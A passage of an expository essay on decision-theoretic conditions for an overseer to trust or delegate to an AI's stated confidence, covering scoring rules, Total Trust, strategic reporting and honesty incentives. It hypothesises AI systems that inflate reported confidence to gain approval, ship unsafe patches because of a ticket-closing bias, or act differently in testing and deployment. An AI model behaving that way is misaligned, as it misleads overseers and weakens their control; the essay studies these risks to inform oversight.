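Suppose that for each of the 1,000 claims someone offers a bet that costs 0.72 and pays 1 if the claim is true. An overseer who knows only that 59.4% of the claims are true declines every bet and gains 0. If the AI decides, it buys the bets on the 600 claims in the top two rows, where its credence is above 0.72. These cost 432 and pay 524, for a gain of 92. An overseer who hears each report and corrects it using the AI's record buys only the 400 bets in the top row, because a bet in the second row is worth only 0.68 on average. These cost 288 and pay 388, for a gain of 100.

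The same sums at other prices give these gains.

| Price of the bet | Overseer alone | AI decides | Overseer corrects the AI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 294 | 344 | 348 |
| 0.50 | 94 | 224 | 224 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The AI does at least as well as the overseer alone at every price, not only these four. Correcting its stated confidence helps only if the price falls between a confidence level the AI states and the share of claims at that level that are true, such as between 0.68 and 0.75.

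If both the minimum and the maximum hold, letting the AI choose never does worse on average than the overseer choosing alone. Take a bet that costs c and pays 1 if p is true. If the overseer's own credence is below c, the overseer would decline, so handing over the choice matters only when the AI would buy. In those cases the bet is worth π(p | A(p) ≥ c) − c on average, which is at least 0 if the minimum at c holds. If the overseer's credence is above c, the overseer would buy, so handing over the choice matters only when the AI would decline. Declining then saves c − π(p | A(p) < c) on average, which is at least 0 if the maximum holds. The overseer therefore needs both rules. Under global trust, the maximum follows from the minimum on the opposite claim. Under local trust, the overseer has to trust the AI about "the patch is unsafe" as well as about "the patch is safe".

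This analysis covers bets on a single yes-or-no claim, with payoffs that the overseer sets. It is not enough for decisions that depend on quantities or for an AI with aims of its own.

### Accuracy by every proper scoring rule

Bets at every price are central to measuring accuracy. A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on your credence in a claim and on whether the claim is true. The rule is proper if you never expect another credence to get a lower penalty than your own, and strictly proper if you always expect every other credence to get a higher one. Squared distance from the truth is strictly proper, but plain distance isn't even proper. If you are 0.7 sure of a claim, plain distance gives you an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a credence of 0.7, but only 0.3 for a credence of 1, so you expect a lower penalty if you exaggerate.

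Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains where proper rules come from, using a theorem that Schervish published in 1989. Suppose you don't yet know what price you will face, and you give each possible price c a weight m(c) for how likely it is and how much is at stake. The expected loss from acting on a credence x is then:

- if the claim is true, the sum of (1 − c) · m(c) over all prices c above x, because you will wrongly decline those bets
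- if the claim is false, the sum of c · m(c) over all prices c below x, because you will wrongly buy them

Over a continuous range of prices, the sums become integrals. The result is always a proper scoring rule, and Schervish showed that, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule arises this way. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof under restrictive assumptions. A constant weight of 2 gives the squared distance, (1 − x)² for a true claim and x² for a false one. Weights that are largest near 0 and 1 give the logarithmic rule, which penalises a confident mistake far more severely than the squared distance does.

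Levinstein (2023), in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, uses accuracy to defend a Trust principle for objective chance. His theorem about Simple Trust applies to any expert and to one claim at a time. You have Simple Trust in an AI about p and its negation exactly when you expect its credence in p to be at least as accurate as your current credence, by every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule that rewards being closer to the truth. You expect the two to be equally accurate only if you are certain that the AI's credence is the same as yours.

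This follows from the betting argument. If the AI does at least as well as you at every price, it also does at least as well on any weighted sum over prices. If it does worse at some price, you will do better under a rule that puts nearly all its weight around that price. On the invented record, the AI's average squared distance is 0.107, and that of an overseer who is always 59.4% sure is 0.241. A lower average alone wouldn't justify trust, as the example of the AI that missed a bug showed.

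Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on counting every strictly proper rule as a reasonable measure of accuracy. Some philosophers hold that squared distance is the only correct measure, which would break the link from accuracy to Simple Trust. Levinstein's practical approach seems more useful to an overseer, because it makes the right rule depend on the decisions ahead. If a team ships a patch only when it is at least 90% likely to be safe, and uses the AI's confidence for nothing else, its overseer needs the AI to be reliable around 90% and can ignore its reliability around 30%.

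### Replacing your view or adding to it

An overseer who trusts an AI could discard their own opinion or combine it with the AI's. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses this choice for AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain. One answer, which he calls AI Preemptionism, is that such a system's output should replace your own reasons for or against a claim instead of being added to them. The idea comes from earlier work on human authorities, especially by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. The main argument for it is based on track records. If an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in any of your own judgement risks making you less accurate.

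The argument is right about some half-measures. Suppose the overseer in the invented record averages their own 59.4% with the AI's stated confidence. When the AI is 95% sure, this overseer is only 77.2% sure and declines a bet that costs 0.80. The overseer therefore gains nothing from such bets, whereas letting the AI decide would gain 68.

But conditioning on the report can move an overseer further than copying the AI would. The overseer who corrects the AI from the record is 97% sure when it states 95%. By their own estimate, this overseer does at least as well as the AI on average, because they hear its credence before choosing and could always make the choice it would have made. *Local Trust* therefore ranks your opinion after hearing the expert's above the expert's, and the expert's above the opinion you started with. If you reflect the expert, the first two are the same and you have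 nothing to add.

Correcting an AI's stated confidence requires a long record of its past claims. Even if an AI's 75% is accurate, 14 or fewer of 20 such claims will be true about 38% of the time, so an overseer who saw 70% and lowered the AI's number would often be correcting an error that didn't exist. With 200 claims, 136 or fewer would be true by chance less than 2% of the time. Until the record is that long, adopting the AI's number may well be the better policy, since correction gained at most 8 on top of 92 in the table.

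Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. An authority may have missed something you know, and an AI's impressive record can lead you to assume it has already considered it. People who defer completely may also be unable to tell when a source has gone wrong, and Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis also ends up with no reasons of their own. The second objection is weaker against an AI that states its confidence, provided its claims are true less often when it is less sure, as they are in the invented record.

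On Lange's total-evidence account, the AI's output is instead one reason among others. In practice, you defer by default and withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds:

- the claim is outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI
- there is evidence that the AI has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- you have reasons of your own that the AI plausibly didn't consider

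The first ground is local deference, and the last resembles Elga's guru rule. Lange suggests either giving the AI the missing information and asking again, or weighing that information yourself. Suppose the AI is 75% sure that a patch is safe, and the overseer also knows that the patch's author broke the login page last week. Based on the AI's record, the odds that the patch is safe start at 68 to 32. If a recent breakage by the author is twice as common with unsafe patches as with safe ones, however sure the AI is, the odds fall to 34 to 32, and the overseer should be about 52% sure.

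The rule is cruder than the idea behind it, though. The AI in the invented record makes a recurring error when it reports 75%, which is a ground for withholding deference. But an overseer who ignored those reports would lose useful information, and the sensible response is to read "75%" as 68%. When none of the four grounds applies, the rule is to defer, which is hard to distinguish from what a preemptionist would do.

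Lange argues that his account also keeps human experts in practice, because they must stay alert to reasons for overriding the AI, and that it gives a case for human oversight that doesn't rest on moral values. The first claim is partly psychological, and an expert who finds a reason to override only one report in a hundred may lose the skill anyway. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect failures. He considers narrow medical-imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation among the closest to meeting them.

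## From trusting a claim to handing over a decision

An overseer who accepts an AI's minimums and maximums about one claim can safely let the AI place any bet on that claim. But most decisions depend on several claims. Whether to ship a patch, for example, depends on both what it fixes and what it breaks, and each outcome has its own payoff. Accepting the AI's minimums on every claim, including conditional ones, does not guarantee that an overseer can safely hand over decisions like these, although Dorst had conjectured that it does.

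### Value

Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would be content to let the expert's credences settle it. To make this exact, they treat an option as a list of payoffs, one for each state the world might be in, with the payoffs set by the overseer's own values. The AI recommends the option with the highest expected payoff by its own credences. The AI's credences differ from state to state, so its recommendation can too. Let S be the policy of always taking the recommended option. The overseer's expected payoff from S is:

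E_π(S) = Σ π(w) · (payoff in state w of the option the AI recommends there), summing over the states w.

The condition they call Value is that E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O) for every set of options and every option O in it. This means the overseer never expects to do better by picking an option now than by letting the AI pick (S).

Value rules out the anti-expert, which would choose the wrong side of every bet, and allows modest experts, such as an AI that is unsure of itself but always closer to the truth than its overseer.

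### The patch that the AI always ships

The counterexample to Dorst's conjecture has three states. Here its numbers apply to a patch that the overseer can ship or hold, and holding has a value of 0.

| The patch | Payoff from shipping | Overseer's credence | AI's credences in "fixes", "useless" and "breaks" | AI's estimate of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a serious fault | 29 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
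| Is useless | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Breaks the login page | −13 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The AI's estimate is positive in every row, so it always ships. The overseer expects shipping to yield 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, and would rather hold.

Yet this overseer can accept every minimum the AI states. If the AI is at least 45% sure that the patch breaks the login page, only two rows remain, one where the patch fixes the fault and one where it breaks the page. The overseer then becomes 0.27 / 0.44, or 61%, sure that it breaks the page, which is above the 45% minimum. If the AI is at least 30% sure that the patch fixes the fault, the same two rows remain, and the overseer becomes 39% sure that it does, which is also above the minimum. The overseer can accept the minimums in the other claims too, including the conditional ones.

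The problem appears only when the two claims are considered together. Separately, the overseer's credences of 0.17 in "fixes" and 0.27 in "breaks" are both within the AI's range, since the AI's credence in "fixes" can be as low as 0.15. But any weighted average of the AI's three possible opinions that gives 0.27 to "breaks" gives at least 0.19 to "fixes", so the overseer is slightly too pessimistic to match any of them. This matters because the payoff from shipping depends on both claims.

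A bookie could exploit the mismatch. Before hearing from the AI, the overseer would pay 0.1 to take the opposite side of shipping (−29, 3 or 13), since by their credences that side is worth 0.26, a net gain of 0.16. If the overseer then adopts the AI's credences, they will also want to ship. The two deals cancel out, so the overseer loses 0.1 whatever the patch does. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookie can do this to someone who adopts new credences if and only if that person doesn't Value them.

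The expected loss is small compared with the payoffs, and Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, who co-wrote the paper, needed computational methods to find the case. Dorst had also proved the conjecture for one natural class of experts, those whose possible credences all come from conditioning a single starting opinion on different evidence. An AI whose confidence also shifts with the wording of a question is outside that class.

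### Total Trust

The repair is to apply the rule about minimums to estimates as well as to credences. Your estimate of a quantity X is the average of its possible values, weighted by your credences. Write E_π(X) for the overseer's estimate and E(X) for the AI's, whatever it is. Total Trust requires, for every quantity X and every number t:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

For example, if you learn that the AI expects the update to take at least 20 minutes, you should expect it to take at least 20 minutes. Simple Trust is the special case of Total Trust where the quantity is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, since your estimate of that quantity is your credence in the claim. The overseer in the table violates Total Trust. They already know that the AI's estimate of the payoff is at least 0.3, so learning this leaves their own estimate at −0.26.

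Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. One half of the proof shows that whenever Total Trust fails, there is a decision the overseer would do better not to leave to the AI. Suppose that on learning the AI's estimate of X is at least 10, the overseer would estimate X at only 8. Now suppose the choice is between X and a sure payoff just under 10. The AI takes X when its estimate is at least 10, but in those cases the overseer expects X to pay only 8. The overseer therefore expects to do better by always taking the sure payoff.

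For the other half, suppose the overseer expects some option to beat letting the AI choose. By Total Trust, there must be a state in which the AI also expects an option O to beat S, the policy of following its recommendations. (It can expect this only if it is unsure of its own credences.) Pick the option and state for which this expected advantage is largest, and call the advantage t. Wherever the AI expects O to beat S by t, O must be its favourite option, since any option it liked better would have a larger advantage. The AI therefore recommends O in those states, so O's true advantage over S is zero. An overseer who knows this will estimate the advantage at zero on learning that the AI puts it at t or more, which violates Total Trust. This argument assumes the AI is never indifferent between its best options, but a longer one covers ties.

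The equivalence holds only if there are finitely many states. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, shows that it otherwise fails in both directions. In one of his cases, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If the game lasts n tosses, the expert learns only that it lasts at least n. The novice can bet that the game will last longer than some number of tosses, with a payoff that doubles each time that number goes up by one. The novice satisfies Total Trust, but following the expert's recommendations can lead them to always bet that the game will last longer than it does, and so never win, even though every bet has a positive expected payoff. Weatherson grants that unlimited payoffs are known to cause paradoxes, so the case is a poor reason for an overseer to worry about patches.

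### Cutting the space of opinions

With three states, you can draw every opinion as a point in a triangle. Each corner is certainty in one state, and the closer a point is to a corner, the more confident that opinion is in that state. The report "at least 60% sure that the patch is useless" means that the AI's opinion lies on one side of a straight line across the triangle. Simple Trust requires that once the overseer learns which side the AI's opinion is on, the overseer's opinion is on that side too.

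Minimums on single claims give only lines parallel to a side of the triangle. Dorst's Trust adds conditional minimums, which give lines through a corner. Total Trust covers estimates, which give every straight line. In the counterexample, the line where shipping is worth exactly 0 separates the overseer's opinion from all three of the AI's possible opinions. That line isn't parallel to a side and doesn't pass through a corner.

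Reflection is stronger because it applies to every convex region, meaning any region that contains all the averages of its members. "Between 60% and 70%" picks out a strip between two parallel lines, which is convex. Its complement isn't, because 50% and 80% are both outside the range but their average, 65%, is inside. With a minimum, both sides are convex, since averaging credences below 60%, for example, always gives another credence below 60%. Straight cuts are the only way to divide the space so that both parts are convex. So if the overseer is to agree with the AI whichever side it is on, we can't ask for more than Total Trust. Applied to single claims, Total Trust reduces to the rule for minimums, and Reflection reduces to the rule for ranges.

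Convexity matters because you can reasonably defer to an expert by averaging the opinions you think it may have. Suppose you learn that the AI is certain whether the patch is safe, but you don't learn its answer. Its credence is then 0 or 1, and yours can reasonably be 0.5. You are still deferring to the AI, even though you don't share its certainty.

The same picture shows that an AI can deserve this trust only if every set of credences it might have is a weighted average of the other sets it thinks it might have and what it would think if it learned that those were its credences. A small change in the credences can violate this condition. Suppose that the AI's credences are (½, ¼, ¼) in the first of three states, (5/16, ½, 3/16) in the second and (¼, ¼, ½) in the third. An overseer who thinks the states equally likely can totally trust this AI. If the middle set were (3/8, ½, 1/8) instead,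 nobody could, whatever credences they started with. Offered a bet that pays 5 in the first state, −1 in the second and −10 in the third, the altered AI would accept only in the second state, where it loses 1.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an AI about a quantity exactly when you expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours by every proper measure. Their proof builds on *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, which extends Schervish's account of proper scoring rules from credences to estimates of any quantity. The result holds for each quantity separately, so it also applies to an AI that you trust only about, say, running times. In the patch example, a measure that depends mostly on whether an estimate is on the right side of 0 gives the AI a higher expected penalty (1.107) than the overseer (1.082). A lower average squared error doesn't guarantee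 Total Trust, even if the AI has one on every quantity. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert with that record that is always at least 40% sure of something its novice thinks is only 20% likely.

### Ten claims at 95%

Even when the overseer rightly accepts each claim in a piece of reasoning, they may have little reason to accept the whole. Suppose that a conclusion needs ten steps, and the overseer is 95% sure of each. Each step has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case the errors never coincide, and the chance that at least one step is wrong is 10 × 5% = 50%. So the overseer can be sure only that all ten steps are right with probability at least 0.5. In general, n claims with a minimum of t each guarantee only

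1 − n(1 − t)

for all of them together, and nothing at all once this falls to zero, which at 95% takes twenty claims. The true figure may be better. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is about 60%, and if one underlying mistake causes all of the errors, it is 95%.

Even the 50% figure assumes that the overseer can accept all ten minimums at once, and hearing them separately doesn't justify that. The die example showed that two minimums can each be safe to accept alone but not together. Total Trust helps if the AI reports on the ten claims jointly. Dorst and colleagues show that if you learn that the AI's average credence across a set of claims is at least 95%, your average should be at least 95% too. You then expect at most half an error among the ten claims, so the chance of any error is at most 50%.

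It is better to ask the AI how confident it is that all ten steps are right. "At least 80% sure that every step is right" is a minimum on a single claim, so an overseer with Simple Trust can accept it. The AI must be good at judging such claims, however, and the AI that checked files was certain of genuine ones but very bad at judging batches of ten. Matta and colleagues propose checking that an AI's confidence in its answer to a two-step question equals its confidence in the first answer times its confidence in the second, given that the first is right. They hold that the AI should pass even when asked about the parts in separate conversations, since the questions are still about the same world. Passing shows only that the AI's numbers are consistent with each other, and the AI that multiplied its credences for separate files would pass.

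People make the corresponding mistake in words when they infer "probably both" from "probably this" and "probably that". Kyburg called it "conjunctivitis", and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses it as one of the patterns for testing how language models reason about probability.

This is pressing for AI agents because their tasks may take hundreds of steps. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 69 steps. If the errors may be dependent, the guaranteed minimum chance is 50% at 50 steps and zero at 100. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained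 evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often errors occur, but it suggests that an AI can be confident in a late step because it has never questioned an early one.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that as tasks get longer, agents' reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. That explanation seems wrong as stated. If the error rate per step stays fixed, positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs and makes flawless runs more common. A rising error rate would better explain the faster fall, for example if one mistake makes the next more likely. In that case, an overseer who measures an AI's reliability on short tasks would overestimate it on long ones, and the AI's confidence in an isolated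 step would be a poor guide to its reliability on the same step late in a run.

### An AI with different aims

Value assumes that the AI chooses according to the overseer's payoffs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). They weigh how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the overseer's, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to. The overseer may be uncertain about all three. They assume that the overseer and the AI both maximise expected utility, but admit that this rarely holds in practice, least of all for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context.

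Their main theorem concerns universal delegation, where the overseer is willing to hand over every decision. When the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims, the overseer should delegate universally only if, whenever they would strictly prefer one act to another after learning those beliefs and aims, the AI does too. The overseer must also come to think one claim at least as likely as another whenever the AI thinks it more likely. So the overseer must not only trust the AI's beliefs but also share its values almost perfectly.

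The proof isolates a disagreement between the AI and the overseer. Suppose that, with certain beliefs and aims, the AI would ship a patch, but the overseer would hold it if they knew about them. Now suppose the AI must choose between two plans that differ only when it has those beliefs and aims, in which case one ships the patch and the other holds it. The AI picks the plan that ships the patch, which is the wrong choice by the overseer's judgment. It can't make up the loss elsewhere because the plans are otherwise the same.

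This argument works only if every such plan is available, and few overseers have that many options. But some proposals come close to universal delegation. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean having AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. An overseer who hands over that much has little chance of keeping the AI away from the decisions on which they disagree.

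Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. Suppose again that a calibrated AI's credence that a patch is safe will be 0.95, 0.65 or 0.20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Shipping is worth 1 to the overseer if the patch is safe and −4 if it isn't, so the overseer wants to ship only when the credence is above 0.8. Suppose also that the AI's developers rewarded it for closing tickets, so it places some extra value on shipping whether or not the patch is safe.

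| Extra value the AI puts on shipping | AI ships when its credence is | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | above 0.7 | 0.375 |
| 1 | above 0.6 | 0.225 |
| 3.5 | above 0.1 | −0.675 |

If the overseer decided alone, they would hold every patch and get 0. A bias of 0.5 does no harm when they delegate, because the AI's credence is never between 0.7 and 0.8. A bias of 1 lowers the overseer's expected payoff, but delegating is still better than deciding alone. A bias above 3 makes the AI ship everything. On other work, even a bias of 0.5 would do harm. If the AI were 75% sure that a patch was safe, it would ship the patch, and the overseer would expect to lose 0.25.

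Herrmann and colleagues also show that when the range of decisions is limited, an overseer can have reason to delegate to an AI whose beliefs they disagree with. Suppose an overseer is 50% sure of rain, and the AI is either 60% or 40% sure. The overseer thinks the AI is so underconfident that they would be certain of rain on learning that it is 60% sure, and certain of no rain on learning that it is 40% sure. Someone will offer a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. If x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the AI makes the same choice as the overseer would alone. In between, the overseer expects the AI to buy exactly when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, the overseer expects to gain 0.25 by delegating and 0 by deciding alone. So the overseer should delegate whatever the price. They still disagree with the AI, since at a price of 0.9 an overseer who learned that the AI was 60% sure would buy the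 bet, and the AI wouldn't.

### Which decisions the AI will face

An overseer usually has to choose whether to delegate before knowing which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues therefore weight each possible decision by how likely it is to come up, and compare the outcomes the overseer can expect with and without the AI. The two calculations may need different weights, because an AI with more options and access will face different decisions.

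In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can reach three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can reach those and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9, so Alice should let Bob act for her even though he judges boxes no better than she does. He could even keep a fee of 1 per box, a simple case of misaligned aims, and she would still get more than by acting herself. In principle she should delegate even to someone trying to minimise her payoff, if his worst option is better for her than her best one.

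A trustworthy AI can also be a bad delegate because of what it can change. Suppose the unbiased AI reviewer, which is worth 0.375 per patch, can also change the production database if it is allowed to act alone. If one patch in a thousand then leads it into a mistake that loses 500, the average loss is 0.5 per patch. That is more than the reviewer is worth, so the overseer does better without it. The reviewer still judges the safety of patches as well as before, so the overseer wouldn't find the problem in its record on patches.

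Herrmann and colleagues argue that their demanding result about universal delegation still matters for real AI systems, since opaque and inconsistent agents should be harder to delegate to than the ideal ones in the theorem. That seems right, but the same argument doesn't extend to their more encouraging results. The table of biases is reassuring only because the AI follows a fixed rule for when to ship, and an AI whose preferences change with context might follow one rule in testing and another in deployment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could treat each decision as a trial and learn from experience whether delegating is worthwhile, but they accept that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

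## When the AI chooses what to report

Simple Trust applies to an overseer who learns that the AI's credence is at least 75%. In practice the overseer learns that the AI said "at least 75%", which is a different fact even if the AI is honest. An AI that is 95% sure could truthfully say "at least 75%", "at least 90%" or "at least 95%". When it picks one of these, the overseer also learns that it didn't pick the others.

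### Fixed and volunteered thresholds

In the invented record of 1,000 claims, the AI is 0.95 sure of 400 claims and 0.75 sure of 200. Suppose the overseer asks of every claim, "Are you at least 75% sure?" The AI answers yes 600 times, and 87% of those claims are true, so the overseer can safely be at least 75% sure after a yes. Dorst illustrates reliance on an expert with a similar set-up, in which a green light comes on if the expert's confidence passes a threshold that everyone knows beforehand, and a red light comes on if it doesn't.

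Now suppose the AI chooses which minimum to report for each claim and always picks the highest one it can truthfully state. It says "at least 95%" about the 400 claims it is most confident in, so it says "at least 75%" only when its credence is exactly 0.75. Of the claims it labels "at least 75%", 68% are true. The AI is just as honest as before, but the overseer can no longer safely adopt the stated minimum.

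The difference comes from how often the AI says "at least 75%" when it could have said more. If it says this about 64 or more of its 400 most confident claims, at least 75% of all the claims it labels "at least 75%" are true. If it does so for 63 or fewer, the share is slightly below 75%.

An overseer who wants to accept the AI's minimums however it picks them therefore needs much more than Simple Trust. The AI might state its exact credence x as the minimum, and the overseer would then need π(p | A(p) = x) ≥ x for every x. The same requirement for not-p gives π(p | A(p) = x) ≤ x, so π(p | A(p) = x) = x, which is van Fraassen's Reflection principle. So an overseer can accept minimums and refuse ranges only if something other than the AI's credence sets the threshold, or if the overseer knows enough about how the AI chooses.

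### The procedure behind the message

Statisticians know this problem from puzzles such as Monty Hall. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses a version with three prisoners. A jailer is going to execute two of them, and Ann thinks each pair equally likely. She points out that at least one of the others, Ben or Cal, must die, and asks the jailer to name one who will. He names Ben. If Ann conditions on "Ben will die", her estimate of her own chance of dying falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have fallen just the same if he had named Cal, so she could have lowered it without asking.

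Ann mistakenly treats "the jailer named Ben" as equivalent to "Ben will die". If the jailer tosses a coin to choose which one to name when both Ben and Cal are going to die, the probability that Ann survives and the jailer names Ben is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the probability that Cal survives and the jailer names Ben is 1/3. Ann's chance of surviving is therefore (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, as it was before.

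Taking a message at face value gives the right answer only if the speaker is equally likely to send it in every situation where it is true. This condition is called coarsening at random. To meet it, the AI must say "at least 75%" as often when it is 95% sure as when it is 75% sure. If the AI only says "at least 75%" or "at least 95%", it must always say "at least 75%" when it is 75% sure. It would then also have to say "at least 75%" whenever it was 95% sure, so it would never say "at least 95%".

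The longer version of *Updating Probabilities* proves that taking messages at face value is guaranteed to work only if the possible messages don't overlap. The answers to a fixed yes-or-no question don't overlap, and neither do ten confidence bands, so an overseer who hears "between 70% and 80%" learns exactly that the AI's credence is in that band. But this is a range report, which Simple Trust doesn't cover. If each report is a minimum or a maximum and no two overlap, there can be only two reports, one on each side of a single threshold. A yes-or-no question whose threshold the overseer has fixed is therefore the only format in which the overseer can always both take the answer at face value and apply Simple Trust to it.

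Sometimes the overseer doesn't know how the AI picks its minimums. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases like this, where taking a statement at face value gives the wrong answer and the correct calculation needs missing information. For the record of 1,000 claims, a cautious overseer could assume the least favourable way of picking. As long as the AI's choice of words depends only on its credence, the lowest possible share of true claims among those reported as "at least 75%" is 68%.

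### What people hear in "at least"

People already make some allowance for what a speaker could have said instead. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, showed each of 1,200 people recruited online one sentence from a newspaper, such as "At least 100 people attended the public meeting". They asked some of them for the lowest and highest likely attendance. The median highest guess was 125 for "at least 100" and 100 for "at least 93". One participant, who had read "more than 110", explained, "if there were 116 people I assume the writer would've said more than 115."

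Linguists call an inference like this a conversational implicature, meaning something a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. Dorst's point about "rather likely" concerns what the words strictly mean, so an overseer can accept it and still consider what they suggest. If AIs usually state the highest minimum they can, "at least 75%" is evidence that the AI is less than 95% sure.

The suggested ceiling depends on the context. "London has more than 1,000 inhabitants" sounds absurd on its own, but it is a sensible reply to someone who wants an example of a settlement with more than 1,000 inhabitants. Cummins and colleagues found that the ceiling weakens when somebody has already mentioned the number, as an overseer does by asking "Are you at least 75% sure?" A fixed menu strengthens the ceiling. If the choices are "more than 10", "more than 20", "more than 30" and "more than 40", then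 "more than 20" suggests "not more than 30". If a review tool offers the AI a menu of minimums, the AI's answers are therefore likely to imply ranges.

"At least" can also suggest that the speaker doesn't know the exact figure. Suppose police are checking whether a hospital had the required three physicians on duty, and an employee says there were at least three. They might conclude that the employee doesn't know the exact number. *Ignorance implicatures of modified numerals* (Cremers, Coppock and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which this inference was more robust for "at least" than for "more than", and its strength depended on whether the question was "how many?" or a yes-or-no question. An overseer who asks "How sure are you?" and hears "at least 75%" might likewise conclude that the AI doesn't know its own credence. That would be a reason to treat its minimums and ranges differently,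 but the wording is weak evidence of this because the AI may just use the phrase out of habit.

### Asking again

Fixing the threshold in advance is a safeguard only if the overseer asks a single question. Suppose the AI says yes to "Are you at least 75% sure?" and no to "Are you at least 95% sure?" The claim would have an 87% chance of being true given only the yes and a 34% chance given only the no, and both figures fit the AI's answers. Given both answers, the AI's credence must be 0.75, and the claim has a 68% chance of being true, which is below the 75% minimum the AI confirmed.

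If the overseer halves the remaining interval with each yes-or-no question, seven questions are enough to place the AI's credence within one percentage point. Only the Reflection rule would justify adopting a number that precise.

A colleague might ask the AI whether it is at least 25%, 75% and then 95% sure, stop at the first no, and tell the overseer, "It's at least 75% sure." The overseer hears only one minimum, but it is the highest one the AI accepted. The same thing happens if the overseer chooses the threshold after noticing how confident the AI sounds.

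An overseer with no record of the AI's past claims should therefore work out which threshold the decision needs and ask only about that one. If a patch is worth shipping only when it is at least 80% likely to work, the overseer should ask "Are you at least 80% sure it works?" An overseer with a good record of past claims can ask as many questions as they like, because they can correct the answers. For example, they can read "75%" as 68% if the AI's past claims of 75% were right 68% of the time.

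### Paying for an honest answer

So far the AI has told the truth, even when its choice of words was misleading. An overseer who isn't sure of that can try to reward honesty. Suppose a ticket costs 0.75 and pays 1 if the claim is true, and the AI wants only to maximise its expected winnings. At a credence of 0.95 it expects to gain 0.20 by buying, and at 0.25 it expects to lose 0.50. It will buy only if its credence is at least 0.75, so its choice shows whether it is at least 75% sure, but nothing more. To get an honest number, the overseer can use a proper scoring rule, which amounts to a bet at a price the AI doesn't know in advance.

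Both methods assume that the AI cares about nothing else that its answer affects. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) points out that standard scoring rules make this assumption, and that an expert with a stake in the resulting decision has a reason to misreport. Suppose a yes gets the AI's patch approved, which is worth 0.05 to the AI. It will then buy the 0.75 ticket at any credence above 0.70. An overseer who knows this can raise the price to 0.80, so that the AI again buys only when its credence is above 0.75.

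*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) works out the corresponding correction for stated numbers. In its model, an AI is scored for accuracy and also benefits if the overseer approves its action. Suppose accuracy is scored by squared distance, so that an AI with credence x expects to lose (r − x)² by reporting r instead of x, and that approval is worth 0.01 on the same scale. Suppose the overseer wants to approve only patches that are at least 80% likely to be safe. If the overseer approves every report of 0.8 or more, an AI with a credence of 0.71 will report 0.8, because it loses only 0.0081 in accuracy and gains 0.01 from approval.

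The overseer should instead approve reports of 0.9 or more. Claiming to be 90% sure lowers an AI's expected score by 0.01 if it is 80% sure, and by more if it is less sure, so only AIs with a credence of at least 0.8 will find it worthwhile. Those between 0.8 and 0.9 will all report 0.9, and everyone else will report honestly. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, for every strictly proper score and whatever credences the AI tends to have, some such bar separates the cases the overseer should approve from the rest, unless approval is worth too much. In this example, approval can be worth at most 0.04, which is how much expected score an AI with a credence of 0.8 loses by claiming certainty.

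The approval rule must be steep, but it needn't be a sudden cut-off. The chance of approval could, with these numbers, rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at a report of 0.90, and the sorting would still be perfect. A gentler slope would let some bad cases through or keep some good ones out.

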